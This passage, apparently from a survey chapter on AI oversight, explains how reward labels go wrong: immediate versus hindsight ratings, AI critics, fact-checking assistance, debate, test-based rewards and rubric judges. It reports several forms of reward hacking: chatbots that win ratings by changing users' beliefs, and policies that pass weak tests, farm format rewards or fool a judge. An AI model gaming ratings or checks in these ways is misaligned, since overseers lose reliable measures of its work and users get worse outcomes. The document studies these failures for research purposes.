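Let s be the user's situation after the conversation and U(s) how well things then go for them. An immediate rating estimates

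average of U(s), with s drawn from b(s | z)

where z is the rater's state of mind after the conversation and b is what they then believe. The chatbot can raise this average by improving the outcome or merely by changing z. In a hindsight rating, s comes from the simulator, which doesn't see the conversation. The chatbot's claims should then affect the rating only through what the user decides to do.

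In the training experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the user, the simulator and the rater. It produced 10,000 training comparisons for each of three tasks: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. True utility was −1 if the user's choice lacked the feature they needed and 0 if they chose nothing. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot trained with PPO gave these results for shopping:

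| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced a chatbot with almost perfect ratings whose users mostly bought the wrong thing.

Liang and colleagues then tested two Llama 3 chatbots with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, participants rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 3.69. After learning whether the product met their needs, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers kept or returned the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. True utility was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for the second. The participants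 only used the finished chatbots, so the study doesn't show how well hindsight ratings from real people would work in training.

When raters judge an episode in hindsight, their labels partly reflect luck. Suppose safe advice always yields a reward of 0.6, while risky advice yields 1 in 60% of cases and −1 in the rest, for an average of 0.2. A rater who always picks the episode that ended better prefers the risky advice 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on these comparisons scores the risky advice higher. Showing raters the average of many simulated outcomes would prevent this.

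The simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step's reward has relative to the step before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the outcomes are correct, so it doesn't cover a faulty simulator.

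Liang and colleagues argue that even when the simulator's predictions are inaccurate, the chatbot has no incentive to distort them, because they don't depend on what it tells the user. This holds for the chatbot's claims, but the chatbot still influences which product the user buys. Suppose a buyer gains 1 if a product works and loses 1 if it breaks. Brand X works 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.2 on average, and brand Y works 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.6. If the simulator wrongly predicts that brand X works 90% of the time, brand X's simulated value is 0.8, and training favours a chatbot that recommends it. This is rating error, and more labels from the same simulator won't reduce it, but data on real outcomes would.

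In the table, utility was only 0.06 lower with the weaker simulator. But its task was mainly to predict whether a product had a listed feature, which is much easier than simulating the effects of medical or career advice.

### Helping raters find mistakes

Sometimes an answer's faults are already visible, but the rater lacks the time or knowledge to spot them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4-based model called CriticGPT to point them out. Critiques of code are hard to judge without knowing the code's faults, so OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one before they ranked critiques. CriticGPT learned from these rankings through RLHF, and most of them compared critiques of code with a known bug.

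CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each answer. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

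The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of critiques, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and some contractors may have accepted plausible but false criticisms.

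McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the assisted ratings, which would have been expensive. They warn that critics may introduce biases that are consistent across raters, which more ratings wouldn't remove.

### Which kind of help works

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what raters should see when judging whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini is accurate. High-quality human raters had already labelled the 1,918 test sentences, and the researchers treated these labels as correct. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict.

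The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. A router would send people the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers wanted to know whether the AI could still help people with these sentences, even though it was less accurate than they were.

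They divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The only selection that improved accuracy significantly was search results and quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. It raised individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%.

The reason becomes clearer when the sentences are split by whether the AI's verdict was right. When it was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with quotations and 61.5% without, which isn't a significant difference. Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. (The split figures imply an overall gain from quotations closer to 6 points than 4, so its exact size is uncertain.)

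The researchers then collected about six ratings per sentence from raters who saw the quotations. Majority votes on the 280 hard sentences were 84.5% accurate. Using these votes for the hard sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. Raters completed about 15 sentences an hour, so six ratings of one sentence took about 25 minutes of work.

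The quotations no longer helped in a later round, when raters from the same pool had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on the whole set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the AI's full output with its confidence lowered accuracy. A developer would therefore have to keep checking whether the assistance still works. The experiment also can't detect mistakes that the high-quality raters shared, because their labels were the standard.

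In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the ratings that a system of three AI agents gave to teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings 21% of the time after seeing an AI rating with a planted error and 17% of the time after seeing a correct one. Because they seldom changed their ratings, the AI's errors did little harm, but its correct ratings could also do little good. After a planted error, 17% of the changes went in the wrong direction, which is about 11 of 312 ratings.

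Debate is a more elaborate form of help, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports that human judges became more accurate after debates on questions chosen so that they wouldn't already know the answers. The judgments they were most confident about afterwards were also more reliable. In the experiment by Jain and colleagues, showing raters two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt. Each side had only one turn, and the sentences were difficult for the AI, which may explain part of the difference.

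### Careful evaluation of a few answers

At 50 minutes per answer, reviewing all 256,000 answers in InstructGPT's training would take 213,000 hours. Reviewing 1% of them would take about 2,100 hours, or one person's working year. Christiano's semi-supervised scheme relies on this difference, since it needs careful evaluation only rarely.

Whether to buy a few careful labels or many quick ones depends on the budget. If developers use n labels to estimate a policy's average quality, the expected squared error is

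bias² + variance / n

Suppose a quick rating takes 3 minutes, is 0.15 too high on average and has a standard deviation of 0.30. A careful rating takes 50 minutes, is 0.03 too high on average and has a standard deviation of 0.20. In 50 minutes, the average of about 17 quick ratings has a typical error of 0.17, while one careful rating has a typical error of 0.20. In 1,000 minutes, the average of the quick ratings still has a typical error of 0.15, but the average of the careful ones has an error of only 0.05.

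A careful evaluation can contain errors, as long as the policy can't predict and exploit them. Christiano's standard is that when two outcomes earn the same expected reward, the policy shouldn't be able to predict which one people would prefer. This is hard to guarantee, because the policy may have information about its own answer that no evaluator can easily get. Christiano gives the example of a system that should draw an original picture but copies an existing one. The system needs to look at only one picture to do this, but an evaluator might have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect it.

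### Replacing the rating with a test

For some tasks, nobody has to rate the answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the policy's final answer with a known one or runs its code on test inputs. Ackermann and colleagues describe the usual reward for mathematics as the sum of two parts:

reward = correctness + format

The first part rewards a final answer that matches the known one. The second rewards putting that answer where the program can find it, such as between two tags.

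The program checks every answer, so there is no reward model and no prediction error. But its test replaces the rater's judgment, and passing a bad answer or failing a good one has the same effect as a rating error.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list. The developers start with three tests and later add a fourth:

| Input list | Correct output | Program that returns the last number | Program that starts at 0 and keeps any larger number |
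|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7, 2 (added later) | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| −5, −2 (never tested) | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Both wrong programs pass the first three tests. One fails the fourth, while the other passes every test but still fails whenever all the numbers are negative.

Detecting rare faults takes many tests. A program that fails on a share f of inputs passes k randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − f)^k. If it fails on 1% of inputs, it has a 71% chance of passing 34 tests, the average number per problem in the study by Wen and colleagues. Lowering that chance to 5% takes about 300 tests.

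Training on an imperfect test can still improve real quality, up to a limit. Under the formula for the best policy, two answers with the same reward keep their original odds relative to each other. Suppose a policy starts with 20% correct programs, 20% wrong programs that pass the tests and 60% that fail. Once training has eliminated the failing programs, half of the policy's programs are correct. If the starting shares are 5% correct and 35% wrong but passing, only 12.5% end up correct. Further training against the same tests does not reward a higher share of correct programs.

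Tests can also reject correct answers. For example, a program that checks for "1/2" may mark "0.5" as wrong. A test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result reached by invalid reasoning.

Policies exploit weak checks, as they did in the coding experiments by Farquhar and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues. Ackermann and colleagues found that policies trained on rule-based mathematics rewards could also focus too much on the format of their answers. A policy that solves hardly any problems can still learn to earn the format reward every time. The coding experiments used deliberately limited checks, and the mathematics experiment used small models, so they don't show how often the largest models exploit the checks used in commercial training.

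Ackermann and colleagues also note that some developers, including those of the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. This makes sense if the rule-based check is nearly exact, because the reward then stays accurate however far the policy moves from its starting point. But without the penalty, the policy can more easily exploit any gaps in the check.

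### Judges that follow a rubric

Developers can ask a language model to judge answers that no simple program can check, such as proofs and essays. They give the model the question, a rubric (a list of scoring criteria), and the correct answer if there is one. The rubric can mix objective criteria, such as a correct result, with subjective ones, such as clear reasoning.

The judge's error also has two parts:

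score − r* = (score − score under a correct reading of the rubric) + (score under a correct reading − r*)

Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives a quarter of a point for each of four pieces of advice. One answer has the right four headings but nothing useful under them, and the judge gives it 1 when it should get 0 under the rubric. A better judge would fix this. Another answer gives all four pieces of advice but also recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. It earns 1 even when the rubric is applied correctly, so only a better rubric would help.

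Policies can learn to fool a judge that has the correct solutions, as they did in the mathematics experiment by Ackermann and colleagues. In one run, the policy's gradient grew sharply as its true reward collapsed. Developers can monitor the gradient without ratings, so it might serve as a warning sign. The judge had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one would probably be harder to fool.

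Debate may also help an AI judge, but the results conflict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the labels a weak judge gives after a debate with those it gives after hearing one AI adviser or seeing only the answer, and reports that debate helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the effect of debate on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a decline in accuracy, and in most settings their gains were not comparable to those of human judges. The first paper also cites a 2025 comparison of debate and three other oversight games, in which every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

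### Costs and remaining errors

In the table, prediction error is the error from extending labels to unlabelled answers. For rubric judges, it is the error from misapplying the rubric.

| Label | Cost | Prediction error | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | A few minutes per answer | Largest on unfamiliar answers | Hidden faults, persuasive claims, a preference for agreement |
| Rating after real outcomes | A rating plus the wait | Often larger, because labels are fewer and older | Luck, and effects that appear after the rating |
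| Rating after simulated outcomes | A rating plus a simulation | Similar to immediate ratings | The simulator's mistakes, and effects beyond its last step |
| Rating with AI critiques or evidence | From about 4 to 50 minutes, plus computing | Larger if the cost means fewer labels | Faults that both rater and AI miss, and false criticisms that raters accept |
| Test or known answer | Writing the tests, then very little per answer | None | Untested faults, and correct answers in an unexpected form |
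| Rubric applied by a language model | Writing the rubric, then one or more model calls per answer | The judge's misreadings, including ones the policy learns to cause | Anything important that the rubric leaves out |
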